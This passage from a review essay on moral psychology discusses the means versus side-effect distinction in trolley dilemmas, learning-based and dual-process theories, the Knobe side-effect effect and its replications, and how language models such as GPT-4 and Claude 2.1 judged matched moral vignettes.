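| Harm expected and caused | 5.75 | 5.44 | 0.31 |
| Harm expected but not caused | 5.34 | 4.67 | 0.67 |
| Harm caused by accident | 2.37 | 2.76 | −0.39 |

People judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect even when the attempt failed and nobody got hurt, but not when the harm was an accident. By contrast, they judged harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions after an accident, but not after a failed attempt.

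A third experiment supports the idea that people condemn actions more than omissions because actions seem more causal. If so, the gap between actions and omissions should be wider for punishment, which depends more on what the agent caused, than for wrongness. The gap was 1.34 points for punishment and 0.97 for wrongness. The gap between means and side effects was no wider for punishment (0.27) than for wrongness (0.34), which fits the idea that this gap does not depend on causation.

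Together, these experiments are good evidence that the means principle depends on intention, but weaker evidence against a moral grammar. Mikhail's rule also concerns what the agent planned, and nobody plans an accident, so his theory would predict much the same result for the burglar. The harmless stories challenge his theory more seriously. If people already see a means as more intended even when a rock takes the place of the victim, a simple rule against intentional harm could produce the pattern without mentioning means. An observer, or a formal model that computes intention from a causal diagram, can apply that notion of intention to any plan, harmful or not.

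The derived model may also explain why so few people could state the means principle. The differences in perceived intention were modest, and Cushman and Young suggest that people may deny any difference on reflection, since both agents knew what would happen. But the model does not explain the effect of contact. In the harmless stories, touching something did not change people's judgments of cause or intention, so they must object to pushing for some other reason.

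### Learning what acts usually lead to

Cushman offered such a reason in 2013. His model distinguishes two ways of valuing an act. We can work out what the act will lead to and value the outcome, as when we think "a lie will hurt George", or we can attach a value to the act itself, as when we think "lying is wrong".

The model's details come from reinforcement learning, the study of how people, animals and machines learn from reward and punishment. A model-based learner uses a model of the world to predict where each option leads, then picks the one with the best result. This is flexible but takes a lot of computation. A model-free learner stores only a number for each act in each situation, based on how well that act has turned out before. This makes choosing quick, but the learner has no record of why an act is good or bad. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food will sometimes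 keep pressing it when it is full, because the stored value of pressing is still high.

A model-free learner updates the stored value after each experience:

new value = old value + learning rate × (outcome − old value)

Suppose a child starts with a value of 0 for pushing people, each push leads to tears and a scolding with a combined value of −8, and the learning rate is one half. The value of pushing falls to −4 after one push, −6 after two and −7 after three.

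Years later, the child is an adult reading Footbridge. If each death counts as −1, pushing the man leads to −1 and doing nothing leads to −5, so model-based reasoning favours pushing by 4 points. The model-free value of pushing is −7. If the two values are added, the total is −3, and the person refuses to push. Throwing a switch has no bad history, so its model-free value is about 0 and the total for Switch is +4. The numbers are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the two values on a common scale, but the example shows how one person can reach both verdicts without a rule. The same person would push the man to save 5,000 people, as the means principle allows.

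Pushing cannot explain the gap between Loop and Man-in-Front. To explain it, Cushman proposes that people also learn the value of choosing a goal. While making coffee, someone may go for the milk out of habit, because choosing that subgoal has paid off before. Choosing the subgoal "harm a person" has usually ended badly, so it takes on a negative value. The agent in Loop has to adopt this subgoal, because the plan works only if the trolley hits the man. The agent in Man-in-Front needs only the subgoal "divert the trolley". If "harm a person" has a value of −2, the totals are +2 for Loop and +4 for Man-in-Front. Most people would then accept both but like Loop less, as they do in *Many Labs 2*.

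Cushman estimated that the means distinction accounts for about half of the difference between Switch and Footbridge. That estimate now looks too high, because in *Many Labs 2* the difference between Switch and Footbridge was about five times as large as the difference between the matched pair.

### Is a bad history enough?

People seem to dislike some acts whatever the outcome. Cushman and three co-authors had participants pretend to hurt someone, for example by firing a fake gun at the experimenter or hitting a plastic doll against a table. The participants' blood vessels narrowed, a sign of aversion, although they knew nobody would get hurt. The reaction was stronger than when they watched somebody else do the same thing, so thinking of the injury does not by itself explain it.

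Miller, Hannikainen and Cushman (2014) linked this kind of aversion to moral judgment. They asked people how upset they would feel about stabbing a fellow actor with a fake stage knife, a violent act that does no harm. They also asked about seeing a football player break a leg, which is harmful but involves no violent act by the observer. Aversion to the acts strongly predicted who would reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when the tests were two years apart. Aversion to the outcomes predicted this weakly or not at all.

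In *Can model-free reinforcement learning explain deontological moral judgments?* (2016), the psychologist Alisabeth Ayars pointed out that the link between aversion to pretend harm and rejecting the sacrifice is only a correlation. People who care strongly about a rule against harm may both reject the sacrifice and hate pretending to stab someone. She also argued that aversion alone does not amount to moral disapproval. A man who witnesses an armed robbery in a café may never want to enter one again, but he will not think it wrong of others to drink coffee in cafés. On her view, people probably also need to recognise that an act breaks a rule, which would bring back part of what Cushman's model was supposed to replace.

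Her most damaging objection is to Cushman's account of the means principle, which compares the histories of "harm a person" and "divert a trolley". The reader of Switch knows that diverting the trolley will kill someone, so she argues that the right comparison is between harming people on purpose and doing things that we know will harm them. Both have bad histories. A child who pulls a toy from the bottom of a shelf, knowing that everything else will fall and break, still gets into trouble. The excuse that the damage was only a side effect works when the good outweighs the harm and can't be achieved any other way, which is rare in a child's life.

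Cushman could reply that this kind of learning applies only to goals and ignores foreseen side effects, but Ayars found little evidence for that. In Miller and colleagues' own data, people with a strong aversion to violent acts were also slightly less willing to accept harm as a side effect, which suggests that known side effects carry some learned value too. A later experiment by Cushman and Adam Morris showed that people can form habits of choosing a goal, but every goal in it was also a foreseen result, so it could not separate learning about goals from learning about foreseen results. Perhaps adults punish intended harm a little more often or more severely, which would be enough to produce a small effect, but nobody has measured whether they do.

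The evidence on pushing is mixed as well. Cushman predicted that typical ways of hurting someone would seem worse than unusual ones. Yet in Greene and colleagues' experiment, pushing a man with a pole, which is unusual, seemed about as bad as pushing him with bare hands. If people had learned to dislike shoving, participants should also have objected more to the agent who knocks a man off the bridge by running into him, but they did not. Later evidence, however, weakens Ayars's argument against learning. She doubted that learning could explain verdicts on Footbridge because they seemed to vary little between cultures, but Awad and colleagues found that they vary considerably.

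### Crockett's three votes

In the same year, the neuroscientist Molly Crockett published a closely related theory in *Models of morality* (Crockett, 2013). It adds a third, "Pavlovian" system to the two in Cushman's model. This system produces reflexes, such as freezing or backing away when something bad seems likely. Each system raises or lowers support for an option, and people usually choose the option with the most support. The model-free system lowers support for pushing a man because pushing people has led to bad outcomes in the past, and the Pavlovian system lowers it because people expect screams and blood.

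Crockett explains the means principle differently from Cushman. When we plan, we follow a branching tree of possible events, and we tend to stop when a branch reaches something unpleasant. Crockett calls this pruning. It saves effort but makes us overlook good results that lie beyond a bad one.

Suppose again that each life is worth 1 point, so that Switch and the trapdoor version of Footbridge both come to 5 − 1 = 4. Suppose also that pruning halves the weight people give to the death and to everything that depends on it. In Switch, the rescue is on a separate branch and keeps its full weight, so the total rises to 5 − 0.5 = 4.5. In the trapdoor case, the rescue depends on the man's body stopping the trolley, so its weight is halved too, and the total falls to 2.5 − 0.5 = 2.

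Crockett's theory avoids Ayars's objection because it doesn't require intended harms to have a worse history than foreseen ones. It also explains the effect without appealing to how people interpret intention. But the trapdoor case is a poor test of the theory, since the agent there acts on the victim, while the agent in Switch acts on the trolley. In the better-matched pair, the prediction depends on how people construct the decision tree. The trolley in Man-in-Front also hits the man before it reaches the boulder. If people follow events in the order they happen, they should prune the rescue in both stories and judge them alike. The theory predicts a difference only if they arrange the branches by what the rescue depends on.

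### Greene's dual-process theory

Greene's theory is older than these models and still the best known. It holds that when we judge a sacrifice, an automatic emotional response against hurting the victim competes with slower, controlled reasoning that favours saving the larger number. Reasoning usually prevails in Switch, which triggers little emotion, but rarely overcomes the strong emotional response that Footbridge triggers.

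The first evidence came from two brain-imaging studies in *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001). Greene and his co-authors scanned people as they judged dilemmas that the researchers had classified as "personal" or "impersonal". In a personal dilemma, the agent would seriously injure a particular person or group, and not by deflecting an existing threat. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active during the personal dilemmas. A follow-up, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), found that difficult personal dilemmas also engaged areas associated with abstract reasoning and control.

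Brain scans like these cannot show that emotion produces the judgment, since judging an act to be wrong may also upset people. Evidence from patients is stronger. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region that helps bring emotion into decisions, are more willing than others to accept sacrificing someone in personal dilemmas.

The definition of "personal" proved weak, and in 2009 Greene and colleagues replaced it with personal force. In *Dual-process morality and the personal/impersonal distinction*, Greene (2009) answered critics by saying that the dual-process theory does not depend on how he had sorted the dilemmas. That is a fair defence, but without some account of what triggers the emotional response, the theory makes no prediction about means and side effects.

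Greene's theory predicts that people will accept more sacrifices when they think harder, and fewer when something stops them from thinking. Researchers have tested this by making people memorise patterns of dots while they judge, giving them only a few seconds, tiring them out or telling them to reflect. A 2024 meta-analysis combined 109 effects from 68 such studies, with 14,003 participants. The pooled standardized difference was 0.06, which was in the predicted direction but tiny and not quite significant (95% interval 0.00 to 0.12, p = 0.057). In studies that used only personal dilemmas, where Greene expects the clearest conflict, the difference was 0.03. Small studies with results against the theory also seemed to be missing from the literature, and correcting for this brought the overall estimate to −0.02.

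Perhaps many of the manipulations did not work. In studies that confirmed theirs had worked, the effect was slightly larger, at 0.11, and significant. But even that is small for a theory that explains a very large gap between Switch and Footbridge. The result casts doubt on the idea that people reject the push mainly because they have not thought enough. That is a problem for Cushman too, because he expects the model-free system to be the more automatic one. The result does not undermine the evidence from patients or the claim that emotion matters.

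The two camps have moved closer. In *Our multi-system moral psychology* (2010), Cushman, Young and Greene argued that moral judgment comes from several systems that interact and compete. Greene (2017) used the distinction between model-based and model-free learning to discuss when we should trust our intuitions, and Greene and Young (2020) treated systems that value actions and outcomes as central to moral thinking. Cushman had argued that "emotion against reason" was a misleading description, since wanting to save five people involves feeling and recognising a push as harmful involves thinking. The remaining disagreement is largely about which features of an act trigger the automatic response.

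### A means without a push

The accounts differ most clearly when the plan depends on the harm but the agent doesn't touch the victim or do anything resembling ordinary violence. Loop is the standard example, and Man-in-Front is the comparison case.

| Account | Should Loop seem worse than Man-in-Front? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Cushman and Young | Yes | The blow to the man seems more intended |
| Cushman | Yes, but by less than a push would add | The plan includes the subgoal "harm a person" |
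| Crockett | Yes, if the tree follows what the rescue depends on | People discount the rescue along with the death |
| Greene's 2001 distinction | No | Both agents only deflect an existing threat |
| Greene's later account, if the response needs both force and intention | No | Neither agent uses personal force |

The small gap in *Many Labs 2* counts against both versions of Greene's account in the table, but it does not refute the broader theory. Greene and colleagues concluded that force has no effect without intention, which does not imply that intention has no effect without force. Greene could accept that using someone triggers a weak response by itself and that force makes it much stronger. The large gap that McHugh and colleagues found for beckoning a man onto the track is harder for Greene to explain, because beckoning is very unlike ordinary violence. Cushman and Young can explain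 it most easily, since the onlooker plainly wants the man on the track, though McHugh and colleagues' comparison was not a pure test of the means principle.

We cannot use Loop to decide which of the other three accounts is right, because all of them can predict a gap between means and side effects. A better test of Crockett's theory would be a plan with a necessary step that is unpleasant but harms nobody. If an agent can save five people only by setting off a sickening but harmless smell, pruning should make the plan less attractive than one in which the smell is a by-product. Neither a rule against intentional harm nor a learned aversion to harming people predicts this difference. To test Cushman's learning model, researchers could compare children whose parents punish careless damage as severely as deliberate damage with children whose parents excuse careless damage. The model predicts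 a smaller gap in the first group, while Cushman and Young's account predicts a gap wherever people consider harm used as a means more intentional.

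## The side-effect effect in people

Cushman and Young attribute the means principle to how intentional a harm seems, but that depends on more than the agent's plan. People call a side effect intentional far more often when it is bad than when it is good, even if the agent's plan and attitude are the same. The side effects in trolley stories are deaths, so this tendency could affect how people judge them.

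### The chairman who does not care

Philosophers have long disagreed about whether anyone can bring about a side effect intentionally. Alfred Mele argued that no one can, and Michael Bratman argued that people sometimes can. For *Intentional Action and Side-Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe put the question to 78 people in a Manhattan park. Each read one of two stories in which a company's vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will increase profits. In the harm version, the programme will also harm the environment, and in the help version it will help the environment. The chairman answers that he does not care at all about the effect on the environment and only wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which affects the environment as predicted.

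Of those who read the harm version, 82% said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read the help version, 23% said he helped it intentionally, which gives an odds ratio of about 15. Knobe then gave 42 other people a story about a lieutenant who orders a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about capturing it. In one version, the order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire, and 77% said the lieutenant put them there intentionally. In the other, the order moves them out of the line of fire, and 30% said he did so intentionally.

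Participants also rated how much blame or praise the agent deserved, from 0 to 6. Across the two stories, blame averaged 4.8 and praise 1.4, and people who gave more of either were more likely to call the side effect intentional (a correlation of 0.53). Mele withdrew his view after reading an early version of the paper.

### How well the result has held up

FORRT's *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to repeat the experiment and records both as successful. In one of them, part of *Many Labs 2*, 7,982 people rated how intentional the effect was on a scale from 1 to 7. The average rating was 5.34 for harm and 2.17 for help, a standardized difference of 1.75, which is seven times the standardized difference between Loop and Man-in-Front in the same project.

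*Quantifying the Knobe effect* (Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder, 2026) used a random sample of 2,295 people from private households in Germany, whereas most other studies of the chairman used people who were easy to recruit. 90.5% said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 7.5% said that he helped it intentionally, an odds ratio of about 116. No earlier study of the chairman had found a higher figure for harm, and only one had found a lower figure for help.

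The size of the effect varied within Germany. After Schmidt-Petri and colleagues controlled for other characteristics, the gap between harm and help was about 20 percentage points narrower among first-generation immigrants than among people without a migration background, and about 11 points wider among managers. Personality made no clear difference. The researchers tested many characteristics without correcting for the number of tests, so they present these results as hypotheses for later studies. The predicted effect was weakest among religious immigrant men with young children, but even in that group the predicted figures were 71% for harm and 43% for help.

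The philosopher Adam Feltz's review *The Knobe Effect* lists early replications with other stories, in other cultures and among children. However, the effect did not appear in an Iranian study, *سنجش تکرار پذیری اثر نوب* (roughly, "Assessing the replicability of the Knobe effect"), in which 416 students judged 16 varied scenarios, with 26 people per scenario. Groups of 26 are large enough to detect a gap as wide as Knobe's, so sample size alone is unlikely to explain the failure. The new scenarios may have worked less well than the chairman story, or the effect may be weaker in Iran. Finding out which would require giving the original story to a large Iranian sample.

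### What "intentionally" means to people

Knobe concluded that moral judgment is part of the ordinary concept of intentional action. On this view, people decide whether the chairman brought about a result intentionally partly by judging whether the result is good or bad, rather than deciding what he did intentionally first and evaluating it afterwards.

Fred Adams and Annie Steadman objected that the answers may reflect how people use "intentionally" in conversation more than their concept of intentional action. People normally say "She didn't do it intentionally" to excuse someone, so a person who blames the chairman may answer "intentionally" to avoid excusing him, without believing it is literally true.

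To test this, Knobe, in *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, asked a question that did not contain the word "intentionally". We can explain an act by giving the agent's purpose only if the act was intentional. If a man trips on his way to the fridge, it sounds wrong to say that he tripped in order to get a beer. Knobe asked 77 people how it sounded to say that the chairman harmed, or helped, the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale from −3 (wrong) to +3 (right), the average was 0.6 for harm and −1 for help. Calling a sentence odd does not excuse anyone, so this is the best evidence that the effect is more than politeness. But 0.6 is only slightly above the midpoint, so people were far from sure that the harm sentence sounded right.

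A second experiment, with 63 people, compared "intentionally" with "intention". Some participants had to say whether the chairman affected the environment intentionally, and others whether it was his intention to do so. These are the shares who answered yes:

| Question | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87% | 20% |
| Was it his intention? | 29% | 0% |

Most people apparently think the chairman harmed the environment intentionally without having the intention to harm it. This distinction matters for double effect, which is about what an agent aims at.

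The best evidence for Adams and Steadman's explanation came much later, from Matthew Lindauer and Nicholas Southwood (2021). They asked readers of the harm story whether they agreed that the chairman had harmed the environment knowingly but not intentionally, and that he was morally responsible and should be blamed. This wording let readers condemn him without calling the harm intentional. They agreed with it about as much as readers of the help story agreed that he had not helped the environment intentionally.

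Sytsma, Bishop and Schwenkler, in *Has the Side-Effect Effect been cancelled?*, suspected that people had accepted the statement because of its second half. They asked 67 readers of the harm story to rank four statements, which combined whether the chairman harmed the environment intentionally with whether he was responsible. About 52% ranked first the statement that he acted intentionally and was responsible, while 21% chose the one modelled on Lindauer and Southwood's. In another study, 54 people rated whether he was to blame before rating whether he acted intentionally, so they did not need the second answer to express blame. They still agreed that he acted intentionally, and none of them blamed him while denying that he had. The samples were small, but this result is very hard to reconcile with the conversational explanation.

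Sytsma and colleagues also asked 50 people to rate all four statements. Half agreed both that the chairman caused the harm intentionally and that he didn't cause it intentionally but was to blame for it. The word "intentionally" may have two senses, a narrow one that requires aiming at the result and a wide one that requires only causing it knowingly and being to blame. This fits an earlier study in which Shaun Nichols and Joseph Ulatowski asked people to explain their answers about the chairman. Those who said "not intentionally" tended to mention his motives, and those who said "intentionally" tended to mention what he knew.

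### Broken norms

Other researchers accept that people mean what they say but doubt that the effect depends on morality. Kevin Uttich and Tania Lombrozo proposed that people treat any broken norm, moral or not, as evidence about the agent's mind. A man who wears a suit to the office may have given his clothes no thought, but if he arrives in a dressing gown, we assume he has something in mind, because custom cannot explain what he did. The chairman who harms the environment goes against what people expect of him, so they learn more about him than they would if he had helped it.

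Richard Holton's explanation also relies on norms. He argues that a person breaks a norm intentionally if they break it knowingly, but follows a norm intentionally only if it guides them. The chairman knows that he is breaking a norm against harming the environment, but no norm guides him when he happens to help.

Knobe himself devised the story that best supports these accounts. *Epistemic Side-Effect Effect* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and colleagues, 2022) describes it. A business leader in Nazi Germany who cares only about profit makes a change that will either break or comply with a law, and obeying the law would send people to concentration camps. People were more willing to say that he broke the law intentionally than that he complied with it intentionally, although breaking it was morally better. This finding is hard to reconcile with Knobe's original explanation. Knobe could reply that people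 immediately sense that breaking any law is bad, even if they approve of it on reflection, but then "bad" comes close to meaning "against a norm".

Norms cannot be the whole explanation either, because people draw the same distinction when nobody breaks a norm or harms anyone. The philosopher Edouard Machery showed this with a story about a thirsty man who wants the largest smoothie in the shop. In one version, the cashier tells him that it now costs a dollar more, and he answers that he doesn't care. Almost everyone said he paid the extra dollar intentionally. In the other version, the drink comes in a free souvenir cup, and he doesn't care about that either. Fewer than half said he got the cup intentionally.

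### Accepted costs

Machery argued in *The Folk Concept of Intentional Action* (2008) that people judge whether a side effect is intentional by whether they see it as a cost. The man accepts paying the extra dollar to get his drink, and people see damage to the environment as a similar cost of the chairman's profit. They call costs intentional because an agent has to weigh them and decide that the goal is worth it. A free cup or a cleaner environment requires no such decision.

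This explains the smoothie story well, but it is less convincing for the chairman, who says he does not care about the environment and so does not seem to be weighing anything. Machery can answer that people assume the chairman sees the harm as part of a trade-off, or think he should. A story by Mark Phelan and Hagop Sarkissian is harder for Machery to explain. In it, a city planner introduces a scheme to clean up pollution, knowing it will put people out of work, and feels terrible about the lost jobs. The planner clearly sees the job losses as part of a trade-off and accepts them, yet most people said the planner did not increase unemployment intentionally.

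The same story is a problem for the idea that a side effect seems intentional simply because it is bad. Knobe and the philosopher Dean Pettit later revised the theory to say that people compare the agent's attitude to the side effect with the attitude they expect. We expect people to be reluctant to harm the environment and pleased to help it. The chairman's indifference is more favourable to the harm than we expect, so the harm seems intentional, but less favourable to the help, so the help does not. The planner's regret is close to what we expect, so the lost jobs do not seem intentional.

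The revised theory also fits the smoothie story, since most people would mind paying more and would be glad of a free cup. It covers more of these results than explanations based on either norms or costs. But unless researchers measure beforehand what attitude people expect, they can choose whichever one gives the right answer for each story.

### The wish to blame

Mark Alicke and Thomas Nadelhoffer suspect that people's answers are biased, whereas in the explanations so far, people apply some concept honestly. On their view, people who read the harm story want to blame the chairman, and then exaggerate how intentional the harm was to justify the blame. Alicke's experiment with the driver hiding cocaine suggests that disapproval can distort judgments in this way.

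In one of Nadelhoffer's examples, a man throws a die, knowing that a six will detonate a bomb and kill someone called Smith. He throws a six. Maćkiewicz and colleagues report that 87.5% of those asked about the killing called it intentional, and 55% of those asked about the throw said that he threw the six intentionally. Nobody can throw a six at will with a fair die, so the wish to hold the man responsible may well have affected both answers. But if the man wants to kill Smith, the killing is not a side effect, so the example does not establish whether the same wish affects judgments about the chairman.

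The German survey also found that, among readers of the harm version, those who called the harm intentional gave more blame, an average of 5.3 points out of 6 compared with 3.7 for the others. The bias would produce this difference, but people would also give more blame if they honestly thought the harm intentional. Some groups differed in only one of the two judgments. Managers, for example, called the harm intentional more often than other people did but did not blame the chairman significantly more.

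The smoothie story is the strongest evidence against this explanation, because nobody blames a man for paying an extra dollar. The Nazi story is nearly as strong, since few people would blame someone for breaking such a law. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, whose emotional responses to harm are weaker than normal, also call the chairman's harm more intentional than his help, which is evidence against anger as the main cause. Blame may still strengthen the effect in stories where someone does serious harm.

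### The same asymmetry for knowledge

In 2010 James Beebe and Wesley Buckwalter used the chairman stories to ask instead whether the chairman knew that the programme would harm or help the environment. People were more inclined to say that he knew about the harm than that he knew about the benefit, even though the vice-president tells him equally clearly in both versions.

Maćkiewicz and colleagues pooled 98 comparisons of this kind, with 12,568 participants:

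| Comparisons | Number | Standardized difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| All | 98 | 0.64 (0.55 to 0.72) |
| Close replications with the chairman stories | 16 | 0.85 (0.62 to 1.08) |
| What someone other than the agent knew | 16 | 0.31 (0.12 to 0.50) |

Some small studies had found unusually large effects. A standard correction for this lowered the overall figure to 0.52, so the effect is probably a little smaller than the table suggests but still clear. The effect was weaker for non-moral norms, which is a problem for the view that all broken norms matter equally. Neither the language of the study nor telling participants that the side effect was unlikely made a reliable difference. The researchers would have expected the latter to matter if people simply thought harm more likely than help.

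The knowledge effect is smaller than the effect on intention, which Maćkiewicz and colleagues use Knobe's original figures to calculate as a difference of 1.53. So harm may seem more intentional partly because the chairman seems surer of it, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Most of the explanations can be extended, if imperfectly, to the agent's own knowledge. "He didn't know" is an excuse, as is "he didn't do it intentionally", so people who want to blame the chairman have a reason to deny him both. Uttich and Lombrozo can argue that breaking a norm reveals what the agent was aware of. Pettit and Knobe's account is harder to extend, because an agent's attitude to a result should not affect whether the agent knows about it. But none of these accounts easily explains why people also credit an onlooker with more knowledge of a bad result, since the onlooker breaks no norm, accepts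 no harm to gain a benefit and needs no excuse. The onlooker effect is small, and nearly half of the individual studies did not find it, so it is the least secure result here.

### Could the effect hide the means distinction?

The average gap between judgments of means and side effects is small when nobody touches the victim. Feltz and May consider whether the side-effect effect makes this gap smaller than it would otherwise be. The man in Man-in-Front dies as a side effect, but because his death is very bad, people may see it as intentional. They would then judge the case much as they judge Loop. On this proposal, people do care about the distinction, but they don't see Man-in-Front as a clear example of a side effect.

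Feltz and May doubt this for two reasons. One is that people who treat the death in Man-in-Front like a means should find that case as hard to permit as Loop, but large majorities permitted both in the studies that found no gap. This argument is weaker than it looks, because most people in those studies permitted Loop, in which the man is a means. If they judged Man-in-Front the same way, they would permit it too. To know whether the side-effect effect lowered support for Man-in-Front, we would need to know how many people would permit it if the death did not seem intentional.

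Feltz and May's other, better reason is that if the effect made side effects look like means, people should rate the two as equally intentional. They cite three studies, including Cushman and Young's experiments and one by Watkins and Laham, in which people rated harm as a means as more intentional. This rules out the strong version of the proposal, in which the difference in perceived intention disappears. A weaker version is still possible, in which the badness of a death narrows the difference.

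Whether we should expect even this depends on why the side-effect effect occurs. The chairman is indifferent to the harm, while the person at the switch is trying to save five people and presumably regrets the one death. The explanations disagree about what this should change:

| Explanation | Should the death in Man-in-Front seem intentional? |
|---|---|
| Broken norms | Yes, if people think that diverting the trolley breaks a norm against killing |
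| Accepted costs | Yes, because the agent accepts the death to save the five |
| Expected attitudes | No, if the agent regrets the death as much as people expect |
| The wish to blame | Mainly to people who condemn the act |
| What the word implies | Mainly to people who do not want to excuse the agent |

The city planner story is the closest of the Knobe-style stories to a trolley case, because the planner also has a good aim and regrets the harm. Most people denied that the planner caused the harm intentionally, so the side-effect effect may be much weaker in trolley stories than in the chairman story. If so, it would do little to obscure the difference between harm as a means and harm as a side effect in trolley stories.

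The effect may be a bigger problem for the questions that researchers use to identify means. Levine and colleagues took "in order to" as a sign that people see an event as a step towards the goal. Yet Knobe's participants were fairly willing to say that the chairman harmed the environment in order to increase profits, although the programme would have made just as much money without the harm. They rejected the matching sentence about help. Someone who accepts such a sentence about a death may therefore be reacting to how bad the death is, while knowing that the plan did not need it. This could be one reason Watkins and Laham found that answers to such questions did not relate to moral judgments as Mikhail's theory predicts. Asking whether the plan would still have worked without the harm avoids the problem more directly, since that question mentions neither intention nor purpose.

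## Vignette tests of language models on means and side effects

Few experiments on language models vary whether a harm is a means or a side effect, and the two most direct tests disagree. Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *MoCa*, found no model that clearly favoured harm as a side effect over harm as a means. Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, found that OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.1 both rated acts as less permissible when the harm was a means, as people did. Both studies used models from 2023 or earlier, so their results describe only older models. Researchers have tested newer models mostly on Switch and Footbridge. In Footbridge, the agent both uses the victim as a means and pushes him, so comparing the two cases does not isolate the effect of either factor.

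### Sixty-two stories from four papers

Nie and colleagues took 62 moral dilemmas from four psychology papers and asked 25 people per dilemma whether the act was permissible, yes or no. Two experts then labelled each dilemma by whether the harm was a means or a side effect, whether the agent used personal force, whether the harm would have happened anyway, whether the agent benefited, and whether the agent acted on the threat or on the victim.

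To estimate the effect of a factor, the researchers averaged the answers to all the stories with one label and subtracted the average for all the stories with the other:

effect = share of "yes" when the harm is a side effect − share of "yes" when it is a means

If a model permitted the act in 60% of the side-effect stories and 45% of the means stories, the effect would be 0.15. The researchers used the probability of "yes" for models that provided probabilities. For the chat models, which did not, they collected only one answer per story, because these models had given the same answer ten times out of ten in a trial on a few stories.

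No model clearly favoured harm as a side effect over harm as a means, though some other factors clearly mattered. ChatGPT, Claude v1 and GPT-4 were much more willing than the other models to permit harm that would have happened anyway, and only ChatGPT and GPT-4 matched people on personal force.

The models were poor at predicting people's verdicts in general. GPT-4 did best, matching people's verdicts on 42% of the moral stories when the options were "yes", "no" and "ambiguous". People were divided enough on 29 of the 62 stories for these to count as ambiguous, so always answering "ambiguous" would have scored 47%.

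The result on means and side effects is weak evidence that the models ignored the distinction, because the stories differed in many ways at once. In one story, the agent can save the people in a building by killing a teenager whose bomb would otherwise kill both him and them. His death is a means of saving them, but it also involves personal force and would have happened anyway. The method of subtracting averages comes from experiments in which researchers assign each feature at random so that the other features even out, but the features of these published stories were not assigned at random.

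This could hide a real effect. Suppose a model permits harm 10 percentage points less often when it is a means and 30 points more often when it would have happened anyway, and that the harm would have happened anyway in two thirds of the means stories but only one third of the side-effect stories. This imbalance raises the model's approval rate for the means stories by 10 points relative to the side-effect stories, which cancels the 10-point reduction for harm as a means, so the estimated effect is zero.

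The study was also too small to detect a modest effect. If half the stories involved harm as a means and a chat model answered "yes" to about half of each kind, the 95% interval around the estimated effect would extend about 25 percentage points either way. The gap between Man-in-Front and Loop in *Many Labs 2* was only 11 points, so a model with the same gap as the human participants would probably have shown no clear preference.

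Nie and colleagues offer another reason why the models differed from people. After reading a small set of explanations, they concluded that the larger models seemed to follow fixed principles and often chose inaction regardless of the story's details. A model that answers "no" in nearly every case cannot show a large effect of any factor. But this can't fully account for the difference, because the same models' answers did depend on whether the harm would have happened anyway.

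### Matched stories with milder harms

Fränken and colleagues avoided much of the confounding by generating their stories from causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. When the harm is a means, the arrows form a chain in which the action causes the harm, which causes the good result. When the harm is a side effect, separate arrows run from the action to the harm and to the good result. The researchers also varied whether the harm was avoidable and whether the agent caused it or failed to prevent it. Each of the three factors has two options, so every scenario has eight versions. GPT-4 filled in the details for 50 scenarios, which gave a set of 400 stories called OffTheRails.

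In one scenario, an architect named Noor can renovate a city park. The work will improve the facilities but deprive residents of the park for a while. In one version, the residents keep their park if Noor does nothing. In another, they lose it anyway because the city has ordered construction there.

Before testing moral judgments, the researchers had 80 people rate how bad the harms and how good the benefits were in ten of the scenarios. The ratings did not differ credibly between the means and side-effect versions, so how bad the harms seemed is unlikely to explain a difference in moral judgments between them. The researchers then kept only the versions with mild harms and mild benefits, because they had found earlier that severe harm could mask the effects of the other factors.

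In the main experiment, 100 people each rated 16 stories on how permissible the act was and how much the agent intended the harm. The table shows the differences in average rating, with 95% intervals.

| Change in the story | Less permissible by | More intended by |
|---|---|---|
| Harm is a means, not a side effect | 0.09 (0.03 to 0.16) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Harm is avoidable, not inevitable | 0.24 (0.18 to 0.31) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
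| Agent causes the harm instead of failing to prevent it | −0.08 (−0.15 to −0.02) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

These are differences in raw ratings, so they can't be compared with the standardized differences from the trolley experiments. Within this experiment, whether the harm was avoidable affected permissibility more than two and a half times as much as whether it was a means. Using harm as a means also affected perceived intention about twice as much as it affected permissibility. We would expect this on Cushman and Young's account, because they hold that the means distinction affects permissibility through perceived intention, and the effect need not carry over in full.

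If anything, people were slightly more lenient towards agents who caused the harm than towards those who failed to prevent it, whereas earlier experiments found that people judge harmful actions more harshly than harmful omissions. In the omission stories, the agent fails to stop a colleague from doing something harmful. Fränken and colleagues suggest that people may judge this differently from failing to stop a runaway trolley.

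The researchers then collected 20 answers per story from GPT-4 and five from Claude 2.1. Like people, both models rated acts as less permissible and the harm as more intended when the harm was a means, and also when it was avoidable. Their ratings of intention were less informative than their ratings of permissibility, because the models often gave a neutral answer or the lowest rating. The less permissible an act seemed to people, the more intended its harm tended to seem, and this relationship was weaker in both models.

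This is the best evidence that any language model has shown the means distinction, but the wording of the stories makes it less convincing. The means version of Noor's story introduces the renovation with the phrase "As a means to" and then names the improvement. But the residents' disappointment does nothing to improve the park. The renovation would work just as well if they were all on holiday and missed nothing, so by the usual test the harm is a side effect in this version too. If the other scenarios have the same flaw, people and models may have reacted more to a phrase that labels the harm as a means than to the harm's role in the plan. This could also help explain why the effect was so small.

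GPT-4 could not reliably write the means version and the side-effect version of a story in the same reply, so the researchers had to request them separately and supervise that stage. A model can therefore rate the two kinds of story differently without being able to write them reliably. The phrase "As a means to" may have made rating the stories much easier than writing them.

### Why the two studies disagree

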